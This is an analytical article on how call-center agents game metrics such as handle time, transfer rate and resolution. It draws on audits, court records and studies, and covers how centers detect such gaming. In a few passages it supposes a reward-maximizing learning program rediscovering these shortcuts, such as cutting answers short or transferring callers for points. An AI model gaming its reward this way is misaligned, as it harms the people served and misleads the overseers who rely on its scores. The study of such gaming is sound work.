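# How call-center agents game their targets, and which practices a learning program would rediscover

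## How call centers measure and score their agents

A call center is an organization or department that handles large numbers of telephone calls, such as those from bank customers, taxpayers or people whose internet has stopped working. The workers who take the calls, called agents, use a phone system that times nearly everything they do. Managers combine those timings with customer surveys and reviews of recorded calls to score each agent. The score can determine who gets coaching, a bonus or a warning.

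Some agents raise their scores without serving callers any better. They hang up on a difficult caller, pass the call to another department, close a case before anyone has solved the problem, or ask for a top rating on the survey. Tiredness, resentment and rivalry may play a part. The same scores could also train a learner, a program that adjusts its behavior by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. A learner does not get tired or resentful. Which of the agents' practices it would still arrive at depends first on what the scores record and who can change them.

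### One call, from the queue to the survey

Suppose a man calls to ask why his tax refund is late. The records his call creates are easiest to follow in the documentation for Connect Customer, a commercial system from Amazon's cloud-computing company AWS.

While a caller waits, the system looks for an agent whose status is Available. According to AWS's *Metric definitions in Connect Customer*, agents set their own status, though a manager can sometimes change it, and an agent on Break or Training gets no new incoming calls. If the chosen agent doesn't pick up, the system offers the call to another agent and adds one to the first agent's count of unanswered contacts. A single call can add to that count more than once.

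AWS's *Data model for Connect Customer contact records* lists the fields recorded once an agent answers, including the time of connection, the seconds of conversation, the seconds on hold, the number of holds and the length of the longest hold. Agents cannot edit these figures, but they control the durations by deciding when to press hold and when to end the call. The record also shows who disconnected, with separate codes for the agent, the customer and a manager who cuts in and removes the agent. The customer code covers both deliberate hang-ups and calls dropped because of bad reception, and AWS warns that it cannot tell them apart. If the agent transfers the caller, the first agent's record ends at the transfer.

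The system then puts the agent into after-call work, the time for writing notes and updating the file. It times this work until the agent switches to another status or reaches the company's time limit.

Call notes go into a case record, where the agent often enters the data, unlike in the phone system. In many centers, the person who took the call also marks the case closed. eGain's *About Case Resolution Reports* counts the first closure of a case separately from the last, because a case can close and reopen several times before it stays closed.

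Some callers receive a survey after the call. The agent cannot change the answers but can influence the caller during the conversation. Separately, a reviewer may listen to the recording and fill in a checklist. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026), its trained evaluators listen to complete recordings, several evaluators assess each agent, and team leaders do not assess their own teams. A team leader whose own results depend on the team has a reason to mark generously.

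### Five metrics and their formulas

Call centers have long cared about handle time because a shorter call frees the agent sooner for the next caller.

*average handle time = (talk time + hold time + after-call work) ÷ calls handled*

*Average handle time (AHT)*, from Genesys, another large vendor, defines the measure as this sum, plus dialing and contacting time for outgoing calls. Every call counts once in the denominator, however short it was.

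First-contact resolution is the share of problems that a center counts as solved in one contact. Where the center keeps case records, it can follow AWS's *cases performance dashboard* and look for cases with a single contact attached:

*first-contact resolution = cases resolved with one contact ÷ all resolved cases*

A center without such records can infer the figure from who calls back:

*first-contact resolution = 1 − (calls followed by another from the same customer within the window ÷ all calls)*

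Management chooses the length of the repeat-call window, for example seven or thirty days. The second formula counts a call as a success if the customer doesn't call back within that window, so a caller who gives up has the same effect on the score as one whose problem has gone away.

*satisfaction score = favorable answers ÷ answers received*

Some centers use the average rating instead. Either way, people who got no survey, or ignored it, appear in neither half of the fraction.

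*transfer rate = calls transferred after an agent answered ÷ calls answered*

Calabrio, which sells software for managing call-center staff, defines the numerator of the transfer rate as the number of contacts that leave a queue after an agent has answered them. A low rate usually counts in the agent's favor. The formula treats a transfer to the right specialist the same as one made to get rid of the caller.

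*schedule adherence = scheduled time spent in the scheduled activity ÷ total scheduled time*

AWS's *Examples of Agent Adherence calculations in Amazon Connect* describes an agent who is scheduled from 8:00 to 11:00 but starts at 7:30 and takes a break from 10:30 until the end of the shift. The first half hour doesn't count because it falls outside the schedule. The agent followed the schedule for 150 of its 180 minutes, so adherence is 83%, even though the agent worked the scheduled total of three hours. If someone changes the schedule afterward, AWS recalculates adherence up to 30 days back, so an agent's score for a past day can rise even though the hours worked that day stay the same.

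### Gaming and the things that look like it

Metric gaming means getting a better score in ways that don't improve the service being measured, or that make it worse. An agent who studies the tax rules to answer questions faster lowers their handle time legitimately, but one who lowers it by telling a caller that his refund will probably turn up and then ending the call is gaming the metric.

Gaming leaves the same call record as honest error, poor training or management policy. Suppose a caller gets a quick but wrong answer. The agent may have misread the screen, or she may never have learned the rule because the center put her on the phones after a short course. Her manager may have told all agents to send such questions to the website, in which case she is following policy and the responsibility lies higher up. She is gaming the target only if she cut the answer short because shorter calls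 improve her score.

To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence of why the behavior occurs. The most useful test is whether the agent would still do it if the score did not count it. A change in the target, a suspicious bunching of calls just past a threshold, or testimony from the agents can help answer that. The test does not require ill will or even awareness, so it also applies to a learning program, which may take a shortcut only because the shortcut raised its reward in training.

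Managers can also improve a call center's numbers without involving agents, by blocking calls, loosening a target or choosing a different figure to report. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, recounts that the agency once aimed to answer 80% of calls within two minutes and blocked many calls to meet that target. From 2019–20 it aimed for 65% within 15 minutes. More recently it has publicized the share of "unique callers" it answers, where a unique caller is a phone number that called at least once in a given week. That share reached 95% in January 2026. Canada's Taxpayers' Ombudsperson objected, in the Government of Canada's *Service Improvement Request*, that the figure does not fully reflect taxpayers' concerns, such as how long they wait.

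### The Canada Revenue Agency's scorecard

The Auditor General's report also gives a complete scorecard with its weights. In fiscal year 2024–25, the agency received more than 32 million calls, of which just over 10 million reached an agent. It had about 4,500 agents at the end of that year. The agency evaluated each agent on eight items.

| Item | Weight in the agent's evaluation |
|---|---|
| Average handle time | 22.5% |
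| Schedule adherence | 22.5% |
| Authentication (checking the caller's identity) | 11.25% |
| Communication | 11.25% |
| Completeness and accuracy of response | 9% |
| Action and process | 6.75% |
| Policy and procedure | 6.75% |
| Agent behavior | 10% |

Completeness and accuracy are together worth 9 points, fewer than communication alone and a fifth of the total for handle time and adherence. First-contact resolution, transfer rate and satisfaction are not scored separately, although the agency surveys a small share of callers.

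The adherence rules required agents to keep taking calls until one minute before a scheduled break, log in no more than five minutes early and log out no more than ten minutes late. When a schedule shifted by 15 minutes or more, the agent emailed a supervisor, who forwarded the approved change to a traffic-control team, which entered it by hand. That team received more than 180,000 such emails between January 2024 and March 2025. The auditors link this workload to how heavily adherence counts in the evaluation, which seems right because a late lunch that nobody enters in the system can lose the agent points.

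The productivity half of the scorecard draws on far more data than the quality half. The phone system times every call, while the agency's evaluators reviewed about 132,000 recordings in 2024–25, or roughly one answered call in eighty. The agency told the auditors that in July 2025 it cut its reviews from eight calls per agent per month to five, but the 2024–25 total averages only two to three per agent per month.

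### How accurate the answers were

Between February and May 2025 the auditors called the agency 167 times and asked up to five general tax questions per call. They made 150 of the calls on the ordinary lines and 17 on the lines for the northern territories. They also listened to a representative sample of 153 recordings from the agency's database, 51 for each line of business, and classified each question as general or about the caller's own account. The table gives the share of accurate responses.

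| Line | Test calls, general questions | Recordings, general questions | Recordings, account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The 17% figure made the headlines, but the Canada Revenue Agency disputed how widely it applies. In its November 2025 reply, *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), the agency pointed out that only 50 of the 167 calls concerned individual taxes and that general questions make up about a fifth of all its calls. Its own evaluators had found that agents gave accurate information 92% of the time that year and professional, efficient service 96% of the time. For the previous year, which the auditors examined most closely, the agency reports 94% accuracy. Its briefing with this number, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025),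 applies it to account questions in one place and to all reviewed calls in another.

Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for the agency, went further, telling the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, "I'd take the 100,000 sample over 167 any day" (*Evidence*, 2025). This is a weak objection. If one treats the fifty calls as a random sample, the margin of error around 17% is about ten points either way, so the result is very poor even at the upper end. A much larger sample made up mostly of account questions does not correct that result, because it measures something else.

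The agency's objection about scope is stronger. The auditors' test questions were all about tax, while real callers with general questions also ask for things like the phone number of another office. In the recordings, accuracy on general individual-tax questions was 50%, though that figure may come from as few as eight calls, since 50% and the matching completeness figure of 38% would fit four and three out of eight. The auditors confirmed high accuracy on account questions about individual taxes and benefits, as the agency says, but they found 71% accuracy on questions about business accounts.

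The agency's ratings also seem to overstate how complete its agents' answers are. When auditors reviewed 51 of its quality evaluations, they mostly agreed with the evaluators on accuracy but not on completeness. For individual taxes, the evaluators had passed 87% of calls as accurate and complete, while the auditors judged 84% accurate and 74% complete. For business taxes, the evaluators had passed every call, but the auditors judged half of them incomplete. In one case, an evaluator had checked a single answer, marked the call accurate and missed that the other answers were wrong. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the evaluators were more lenient than the auditors in each of these comparisons.

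The agency accepted the findings and committed to finishing a review of its evaluation framework by September 2026, with more emphasis on completeness and accuracy relative to the other criteria.

The audit shows what the agency rewarded and that many answers were wrong, but it does not connect the two, so none of this is evidence that agents gamed the scorecard. At the hearing of October 23, 2025, Auditor General Karen Hogan said that her office had probably not uncovered all the root causes (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #11 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). The causes she named were the number of agents, the tools they had for finding answers, slow identity checks and too little coaching. In 2024–25 the agency spent over 130,000 hours on quality evaluations and 2,200 hours on the coaching, feedback or training that came out of them. The latter is under half an hour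 per agent for the year. At the December hearing a committee member blamed short contracts and hurried training, and said that the job normally takes two or three years to learn.

The call times do not suggest rushing either. On the test calls about individual taxes, the auditors spent an average of 16 minutes with the agent, including three on hold, and still got mostly wrong answers. Across the agency, the average answered call lengthened from about 10 minutes in 2019–20 to 16 minutes in 2024–25. Some agents may still have rushed, since an average can hide them and harder questions could have pushed it up. But poor training and poor tools explain a long call with a wrong answer better than gaming does.

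### What rushing would be worth

We can use the scorecard to calculate what an agent stood to gain. The audit lists the weights but not the rule that turns minutes or errors into points, so we assume the simplest rule, in which each component scales linearly from zero to its full weight. In a hypothetical case, an agent rushes, which raises the handle-time component from 60% to 80% of its maximum and lowers the accuracy component from 90% to 50%.

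*gain from handle time = 0.20 × 22.5 = 4.5 points*

*loss from accuracy = 0.40 × 9 = 3.6 points*

The agent's score rises by 0.9 points even though the agent gives wrong or incomplete answers far more often than before. Because handle time counts two and a half times as much as accuracy, each point of improvement on handle time offsets a decline of two and a half points on accuracy. Accuracy would have to drop to 40% to cancel the agent's gain.

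Rushing therefore raises the agent's overall score unless other components fall. The communication component might fall, because a rushed caller may well sound rushed on the recording. A drop of eight percentage points in that component would cancel the 0.9-point gain.

Weak reviewing, by contrast, increases the net gain. In the individual-tax evaluations that the auditors rechecked, evaluators had passed at least half of the incomplete calls. If evaluators miss half of the lapses, the accuracy loss falls to 1.8 points and the net gain rises to 2.7 points. Reviewing only a few calls doesn't change the expected loss if evaluators pick them at random, but it makes monthly scores depend more on luck. With five reviews a month, an agent whose calls pass half the time will pass at least four reviews in about 19% of months.

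This result depends partly on the assumption that scoring is linear. If the agency scored handle time as pass or fail, an agent already under the target would gain nothing by going faster, while one just above it would gain a great deal. Quality scores can also drop sharply. In AWS's system, an automatic fail on one question fails the whole form. Under a rule like that, an agent could lose all 45 quality points for a single lapse.

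The score also depends on which minutes the agent cuts. In the recordings, an identity check by personal questions took five minutes on average, so skipping it would save time, but authentication has its own line on the scorecard. An agent who skipped it every time, and whose evaluators noticed, would lose 11.25 points to gain the same 4.5. Under these weights, an agent who wants to save time would score higher by shortening the answer instead.

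## Hanging up on callers

An agent can also shorten a call by hanging up before the caller has explained the problem. The call still counts as answered, and its few seconds are still included in the average handle time.

### What five dropped calls do to an average

An agent who answers 60 calls in a day with an average handle time of 480 seconds does exactly eight hours of work. Suppose she hangs up on five of the callers after ten seconds each and handles the other 55 as usual.

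*new average = (55 × 480 + 5 × 10) ÷ 60 = 26,450 ÷ 60 ≈ 441 seconds*

Her average falls by 39 seconds, or about 8%. To get the same result honestly, she would have to trim 39 seconds from every call.

The hang-ups also free about 39 minutes of her day. If she uses that time to take more calls, she takes about 65 in eight hours, hanging up on about five and serving the other 60. The center then loses less than a minute of work, and the people harmed are the callers she cut off, who have to wait in the queue again.

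If she rests instead, her colleagues have to serve those callers. In a team of ten, the other nine take 545 calls instead of 540 and work 40 minutes longer in total. Their averages stay at 480 seconds, so she looks faster than they do, partly because they are doing some of her work. The team's average also improves, to 476 seconds, because it includes five very short calls, even though the total time spent on the phone rises by 50 seconds.

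How much rest she gets depends on the queue. The next call arrives at once on a busy day, but on a quiet day she goes to the back of the line if the system gives each call to whoever has been free the longest. Waiting for a call does not count as handle time, but after-call work does, so if she pretended to write notes for the rest of the eight minutes after each hang-up, her average would go back to 480 seconds.

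Hanging up does not affect an agent's schedule adherence, since she is at her desk and in the right status, but it can hurt her first-contact resolution rate. If the center infers resolution from repeat calls and counts each repeat against the agent who took the first call, five callbacks from 60 calls lower her rate by about eight percentage points. A scorecard like the Canada Revenue Agency's, which weights handle time heavily and leaves out resolution, has no such penalty.

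Managers argue that a one-second change in a large call center's average service time can raise or lower costs by millions of dollars a year (Gans, 2014). Hanging up on callers saves none of that money if they call back.

### An Israeli bank in 1999

The best numbers on hang-ups come from a small call center at an Israeli bank, where at most 13 regular agents and five internet-support agents worked at a time. Brown, Gans and colleagues analyzed the record of every call from 1999 in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (2005). More than 1.2 million calls came in, and in about 450,000 of them the caller asked for an agent.

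From January to October, 7% of the calls that agents answered lasted less than ten seconds. The center's manager found out that agents were causing most of these calls by hanging up on customers, and in October the center took steps to stop it. In November and December, the share was 2%.

Between 30,000 and 40,000 callers a month asked for an agent, and about 80% of them reached one. If 2% is the normal rate of very short calls, the extra five percentage points come to 1,200 to 1,600 calls a month. Some of the fall in short calls may have other causes, since one aspect of the service-time data also changed at the end of October. The remaining 2% may include hang-ups by agents as well as wrong numbers and bad lines.

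The paper gives two explanations for this behavior. The manager found that these agents hung up to get extra rest. Brown and colleagues add that agents often abandon customers because of distorted incentives, especially ones that overvalue short talk time or the number of calls handled. They give no evidence for this general claim at that point in the paper, and they do not say that the bank rewarded either one.

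So the bank case is good evidence that agents hang up, but weaker evidence that they do it to improve a score. An agent who only wants a rest would presumably still hang up if nobody measured handle time. If so, she is avoiding calls rather than gaming the metric, even though hanging up improves the average. The two can be hard to separate, because an agent who wants a rest might hang up to avoid taking an official break that would count against her.

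Detecting these hang-ups required records of individual calls, because in averages, an agent who hangs up on one caller in twelve just looks slightly faster. Mandelbaum, Sakov and Zeltyn (2001) explain in *Empirical Analysis of a Call Center*, an earlier study of the same bank, that call centers commonly averaged their records over 15 minutes or more and then erased the individual calls. One of the three had been trying for over four years to get call-by-call data from any center.

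### The Houston 911 operator

Crenshanda Williams answered emergency calls at the Houston Emergency Center for about a year and a half, until 2016. According to FOX 26's *Houston 911 operator guilty of hanging up on emergency calls*, reports from the center's recording database attributed thousands of calls shorter than 20 seconds to Williams hanging up. In 2018 a jury convicted her of interfering with an emergency call, a misdemeanor, and she received 18 months of probation with ten days in jail as a condition.

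The conviction was based on calls from one man. According to the Court of Appeals for the First District of Texas in *Crenshanda Williams v. The State of Texas* (2019), he ran out of a gas station during an armed robbery in March 2016 and dialed 911. Williams ended his first call without speaking. About 30 seconds later he reached her again and got as far as the word "robbery" before she hung up. His third call, a minute after that, went to another operator, who took the report. When an operator hangs up, the center's phone system does not transfer the call to someone else, so the caller has to dial again.

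Williams told police that she hung up because she "didn't want to talk." She often did it after the beep in her headset, before she heard anything from the caller. She said that it happened a lot during two months of personal difficulty, and that anger at a supervisor could also lead to it. None of these reasons involves handle time, and the court's opinion describes no target for the length of calls.

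A different score, for time logged in, did play a part, though. The center expected operators to be logged in for at least six hours and 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Williams had missed this target because of long breaks, and her supervisor had spoken to her about it. Operators could stop calls from reaching them by setting their status to "Not Ready," but a manager testified that how an operator used the status settings was among the most important factors in her evaluation. Williams told the police that she could have used "Not Ready" instead of hanging up, but that it would have shown her supervisors she wasn't taking calls and that the time "is counted against me."

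She wanted to avoid callers for reasons unrelated to the metric, but the metric influenced how she avoided them. If she had gone "Not Ready," the system would have sent the calls to her colleagues and the callers would not have noticed. Hanging up cut the callers off but kept her time looking good. A learning program doesn't have bad days, so only the part of this explanation about the score could apply to it.

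Her lawyers argued that the phone system was at fault for not rerouting the calls, and that other operators also had high numbers of short calls. The court rejected both arguments. It held that Williams had already interfered with the call by the time the system failed to reroute it, and that she knew how the system worked. Still, an operator can have many short calls without doing anything wrong. Her supervisor testified that some short calls are legitimate. For instance, an operator may end a silent call after asking three times about the emergency and checking whether the caller is hearing-impaired.

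### Dropped calls at the US tax agency

Investigators rarely get an admission like the one in Houston. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has twice listened to samples of calls to IRS phone lines. Both times it found that many calls had ended too early, but it could not establish that agents had ended them on purpose.

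The first review followed nearly 250 complaints from taxpayers in early 2024, some of whom said that agents had disconnected them instead of answering their questions. For TIGTA's *Limited Testing Shows Taxpayers Generally Received Courteous and Professional IRS Telephone Service* (October 2025), evaluators listened to 831 recordings from five phone lines in April and May 2024 and found that 128 of the calls (15%) had dropped or disconnected. The busiest line received about two-thirds of the calls on those lines but supplied less than 40% of the sample, so 15% is not a good estimate for the five lines together, let alone for all IRS calls.

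Most of these calls ended while the taxpayer was on hold, and the evaluators could not tell whether the agent had disconnected, the taxpayer had given up or the system had failed. In 24 of the 831 calls, the evaluators noted very long or very frequent holds, with waits of between 15 and 80 minutes, and some callers surely hang up during waits that long. Under IRS procedure, agents who return from a hold and hear nothing should wait 30 seconds and then disconnect, so an agent who does this after the caller has left has done nothing wrong.

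The timing also makes it unlikely that agents ended most of these calls to lower their handle time. Hold time counts toward handle time, so an agent who wanted a low average would do better to hang up at the start. An agent who wanted a rest might well put a caller on hold, but on a recording this would sound much like an ordinary hold.

The second audit, TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (June 2026), used a smaller but better-designed sample. Auditors drew a stratified random sample of 200 recordings from nearly 3.8 million calls made between February and May 2025. In 22 of the recordings, the call dropped, the agent disconnected it, or a promised transfer never happened.

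| What happened | Calls out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The call dropped before the taxpayer's issue was resolved | 8 |
| The agent disconnected before the issue was resolved | 5 |
| The agent announced a transfer, but the call ended without one | 9 |

Only the five calls in the middle row are known to have ended because the agent disconnected them, and even these may have been accidents. IRS managers told the auditors that dropped and disconnected calls may result from system issues, human error or an agent intentionally ending the call, but did not say how often each occurs. The 13 dropped or disconnected calls make up 6.5% of this sample, compared with 15% of the earlier one. The two reviews covered different lines and drew their samples differently, so the lower percentage does not show that the problem became less common.

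Neither review was set up to find out why a call ended. When a call goes dead during a hold, the recording may contain nothing that explains it. A sample of a few hundred calls from a large agency also includes very few from any one agent, so these samples would probably not reveal an agent who hung up five times as often as everyone else, as police told Williams she had.

The written notes don't help much either. IRS policy required agents to document a call that dropped because of a problem with the phone connection, but not one that ended for other reasons, so an agent who hung up on purpose didn't have to record it. TIGTA recommended that agents document every dropped, disconnected or failed transfer call, with the circumstances if they know them. Such a rule would still depend on agents reporting their own misconduct. The IRS agreed with the recommendation, but it planned only to send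 an alert reminding staff of the procedures, rather than make the rule change the auditors had asked for.

### How to find the hang-ups

IRS managers told TIGTA that they could not build a system to track dropped calls because it is hard to determine where a disconnection originates. But the IRS's *Accounts Management and Compliance Guide for System Administrators/Analysts* (2025) lists a "Short Call" report and an "Agent Call Detail" report among those available to its call centers. It does not specify how short a call must be to appear in the "Short Call" report. A short-call report can catch an agent who hangs up after ten seconds, but it would miss most of the calls in TIGTA's first sample if, as seems likely, those callers had already talked to an agent for a while before going on hold.

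Listening to random recordings is a slow way to catch even the obvious cases. If an agent hangs up on one caller in twelve and a reviewer listens to five of her calls a month, the reviewer has about a 35% chance of hearing a hang-up that month. If she hangs up on one caller in sixty, the chance is about 8%. The phone system's log covers every call, so it is a much better place to start.

Barned-Smith reports in *Houston dispatcher sentenced for hanging up on thousands of callers* that routine monthly audits had turned up the high number of calls under 20 seconds. Williams's supervisor then took a sample of five workdays, counted the short calls and picked out those in which Williams had hung up first. The supervisor searched these for cases where someone called back from the same number and reported a serious event to another operator.

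A fraud examiner from the district attorney's office later compared the ten operators with the most calls under seven seconds, concentrating on callers who dialed again within five minutes. Williams had significantly more calls at every length below seven seconds than any of the other nine. Her short calls had jumped after supervisors stopped monitoring her closely, which suggests that monitoring had restrained her, though it would take an experiment to rule out other changes in her life as the cause.

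Each stage removes an innocent explanation. Checking who hung up first excludes callers who changed their minds, and a quick callback suggests the person still needed help. Comparing the agent with colleagues helps rule out a fault that affects everyone's phone. The log cannot show why an agent ended the calls, and in Houston the reason came from the interview.

The record of who disconnected has gaps. AWS, for example, uses the same code for customers who hang up and customers who lose reception. An agent can also get the caller to hang up by answering and staying silent. TIGTA found calls in its first sample in which the agent never connected to the taxpayer, who eventually hung up. The evaluators did not establish the cause, and a broken headset could have the same effect. But a log that records the caller as disconnecting would hide any agent who did this deliberately.

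Counting short calls also catches frequent offenders more reliably than occasional ones. Suppose 2% of calls are very short for innocent reasons, as might have been true at the Israeli bank after the manager stepped in. An agent with 1,200 calls a month would then have about 24 short ones, and chance would often move that number up or down by five. If she hangs up on five callers a day over 20 workdays, her total rises to over 120 and she is easy to find. If she hangs up on one caller every other day, it rises to about 34, a number that a few honest agents in a large center would also reach by chance. Those ten hang-ups lower her monthly average by only about four seconds, so agents who rarely hang up are harder to catch but also gain less.

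### Waiting past the threshold

If a report lists every call under 20 seconds, an agent who knows the limit can avoid being listed by hanging up at 25 seconds instead of ten. In the earlier example, this would raise her average handle time from 441 seconds to 442. Even if she waited a full minute before each of the five hang-ups, her average would be 445, and she would keep most of the reduction.

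Waiting out the limit has other drawbacks for the agent. By 25 seconds most callers have started to describe their problem, so a reviewer who finds the recording will hear the agent cut them off, which is harder to blame on a bad line. The agent also has to sit through the part of the call that she may be trying to avoid. Williams didn't want to talk to people, and so many of her calls ended within seven seconds that she showed no sign of waiting out a limit. Waiting makes more sense for an agent who cares only about the average. No agent in the bank and Houston cases is known to have done it, so for now it is only a possibility inferred from the arithmetic.

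A center could look for this by checking whether calls just over the limit become more common after agents learn the limit. It could also replace the sharp limit with a mixture model, which Brown and colleagues suggest as a more sophisticated alternative to deleting every call under ten seconds from their data. The model treats the calls as a blend of two groups, such as hang-ups that cluster at a few seconds and real conversations that mostly last minutes, and estimates the size and spread of each. It then gives a 12-second call a probability of being a hang-up. They proposed the method for analyzing service times, but a manager could use it to estimate how many hang-ups each agent has. It would work poorly for an agent who always waited a minute before hanging up, because many real calls are that short.

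A check for callbacks is harder to get around. A center can search for every call, of any length, that the agent ended and that was followed within five minutes by another call from the same number. Waiting a little longer before hanging up does not help the agent, since the caller still needs an answer. The search will produce false alarms, such as callbacks from people who forgot to ask something, so someone has to listen to the recordings.

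The center can also remove the reward for hanging up. If it left calls of ten seconds or less out of the average, the agent in the example would be back at 480 seconds, but she could recover nearly all of the gain by hanging up at eleven seconds. A better fix is to count the original call and the callback as one call, and to add the time a colleague spends on the callback to the record of the agent who hung up.

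*corrected average = (55 × 480 + 5 × 10 + 5 × 480) ÷ 60 = 28,850 ÷ 60 ≈ 481 seconds*

With the correction, hanging up makes the agent's average slightly worse. But the correction works only for callers who call back from a number the center can match. A caller who gives up still counts as a ten-second call.

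## Transferring callers and giving the quickest answer

An agent can shorten a call by transferring the caller to a colleague or by giving whichever answer takes the least time. Sometimes the caller needs exactly that, so this kind of gaming is harder to detect than hanging up on people, which produces very short calls and callbacks from annoyed customers.

### What a transfer does to handle time

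The agent in the earlier example handles 60 calls a day at an average of 480 seconds. Suppose five of her callers have problems that take 20 minutes each to solve, so the other 55 calls take 22,800 seconds in total. She transfers each of the five after two minutes.

*new average = (22,800 + 5 × 120) ÷ 60 = 390 seconds*

Her average falls by 90 seconds, more than twice as much as when she hung up on five callers after ten seconds. Ten seconds was too short to know which calls would be long, but after two minutes she usually has a fair idea, so she can transfer the longest ones.

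The agent's record of a call ends when she transfers it, but the caller is still on the phone. Suppose she transfers a 20-minute call after two minutes, and the caller waits five minutes for a second agent, who starts over and also needs 20 minutes. The caller spends 27 minutes on the phone instead of 20, and the center pays for 22 minutes of work instead of 20. If the second agent is a specialist who can solve the problem in ten minutes, the caller is done after 17 minutes and the center pays for only 12. The first agent's record is the same in both cases. Some callers never reach a second agent, like those on the US tax lines whose promised transfers never happened.

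Marking agents down for a high transfer rate discourages useful transfers along with needless ones. As with callbacks, a center can instead count all the time anyone spends on the problem toward the first agent's handle time. The table shows her average in seconds under both ways of counting.

| What she does with the five long calls | Only her own time counts | Both agents' time counts |
|---|---|---|
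| Solves them herself | 480 | 480 |
| Transfers them to someone no faster | 390 | 490 |
| Transfers them to a specialist who is twice as fast | 390 | 440 |

When both agents' time counts, she gains only from transfers that save work, but her score then depends on how fast her colleagues are, which she can't control. A specialist's minute also tends to cost more than hers, so a center that wanted to save money would have to give it more weight. Neither column includes the caller's five-minute wait between agents, which would raise the last two figures in the right-hand column to 515 and 465.

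### When an agent should transfer

Researchers use the word gatekeeper for a first-line worker who can either handle a request or pass it to an expert. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who diagnoses a customer's problem and then decides whether to try to solve it or refer the customer to a specialist. Her chance of success falls as the problem gets more complex. Shumsky and Pinker use the costs of the gatekeeper's and the specialist's work to derive the share of customers the firm would want her to refer.

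As a simplified example, suppose an attempt by the gatekeeper costs $4, a specialist costs $10, and the customer goes to the specialist if the attempt fails. Let *p* be the gatekeeper's chance of success.

*cost of referring at once = 10*

*cost of trying first = 4 + (1 − p) × 10*

Trying first is cheaper whenever *p* is above 40%. If her chance of success falls evenly from 100% on the easiest problem to zero on the hardest, she should try the easiest 60% and refer the rest. The best transfer rate in this example is therefore 40%, and a manager who pushed it down to 10% would pay for many failed attempts.

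The gatekeeper knows how hard each problem is and how good she is at solving it, but the firm knows neither. Shumsky and Pinker show that a bonus based only on the referral rate does not always get the firm the best result, and that the firm may also need a bonus for the number of customers served. A rate might fail on its own because an agent could refer exactly 40% of her customers and still spend as long as she liked on each call, or refer the wrong 40%.

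A single target also suits some agents better than others. Suppose a less skilled colleague solves the easiest problems only 80% of the time, and her success rate falls evenly to zero for the hardest. She should refer half of her customers. Shumsky and Pinker find two solutions for a firm with two such types of gatekeeper. It can offer two contracts, so that each type picks a different one, or a single contract that leads both types to the right decisions.

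### A bank that penalized transfers

*The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes how managers at a mid-sized US bank tried to change their agents' transfer decisions with a new scorecard. When the managers looked at calls about access to online banking in late 2017, they found that some agents transferred 3.8% of them and others as many as 36.9%. The new scorecard, which affected bonuses and shift assignments, took effect on April 1, 2018. The median agent's transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after it. Between the twelve months before and the twelve months after, it fell from 13.9% to 9.8%.

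One of the researchers describes the scoring rule in ICMI's *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard*, an article for call-center managers. Every call starts at 80 points. The agent earns up to 20 more for resolving or transferring it in less than 85% of the average handle time for that type of call, and loses 20 for any transfer. Her productivity score is the average of all her calls that month. If every call inside the time limit earns the full bonus, a call has four possible results.

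| | Inside the time limit | Over the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| She resolves the call | 100 | 80 |
| She transfers the call | 80 | 60 |

A quick transfer is therefore worth as much as a slow solution. Suppose the agent has a probability *p* of solving the problem within the limit and a probability *f* of exceeding the limit and still having to transfer the caller.

*expected points for keeping the call = 80 + 20p − 20f*

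A quick transfer earns her 80 points, so it is the better choice only when *f* is larger than *p*. This is roughly what the managers wanted, since they hoped agents would transfer long problems early and keep the short ones. But the rule works badly once the limit has passed. A solution then earns 80 points and a transfer 60, and extra minutes don't lower the agent's score because it is an average per call. If she cared only about these points, she would keep a caller for another hour on a small chance of solving the problem herself.

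The fall in the median transfer rate suggests that many agents had been transferring callers they could have kept. Earlier versions of the productivity score included handle time, so some agents may have transferred callers to keep their average handle times low. But agents may equally have overcorrected afterward, keeping callers they should have transferred. The comparison has no control group, and we can't tell from a lower transfer rate whether callers got better help.

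Transfer rates above the 85th percentile did not show the same drop. Perhaps the agents who transferred the most did so because they couldn't solve the problems, in which case a penalty would lower their pay without changing much else. The ICMI article similarly says managers should find out whether an agent who transfers often lacks skill or motivation, because a lack of skill calls for training.

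### Experiments on the decision to transfer

The bank's data mix the effect of the points with everything else that happens in a call center. To isolate that effect, Hathaway and colleagues turned the agent's decision into a simple game and had people play it online for money.

Each player has a fixed amount of time to handle a series of requests. The first attempt at a request takes 10 units of time and has a 50% chance of solving it. If it fails, the player can make a second attempt, which always works but takes longer, or transfer the request and start on the next one. Each solved request earns 100 points. In the first experiment another request is always waiting, so the best strategy is whichever earns more points per unit of time. Here is how the two strategies compare when the second attempt takes 30 units.

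*always transfer = (0.5 × 100) ÷ 10 = 5 points per unit of time*

*always continue = 100 ÷ (10 + 0.5 × 30) = 4 points per unit of time*

Transferring earns 25% more than continuing. But if the second attempt takes only 15 units, continuing earns 5.7 points per unit and is better. The two strategies earn the same when the second attempt takes 20 units. A penalty of 10 points per transfer lowers the rate for transferring to 4.5 points per unit and moves the break-even point to about 24 units.

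The player transfers the caller because a new request is a better use of the time, and what happens to the old request afterward doesn't affect the points. A player can arrive at this strategy without being tired or disliking the caller.

The 273 participants' choices mostly changed in the direction the model predicts. Without a penalty, they transferred 68% of unsolved requests when the second attempt took 30 units and 36% when it took 15. With the penalty, they transferred 55% and 26%. The penalty makes transferring less profitable, which justifies some of this drop, but participants cut back more than the money justified. Where transferring had the same 12.5% advantage in both versions, they transferred 65% of the time without a penalty and 55% with one. Hathaway and colleagues estimate the excess reduction at about 14 percentage points when neither choice has an advantage.

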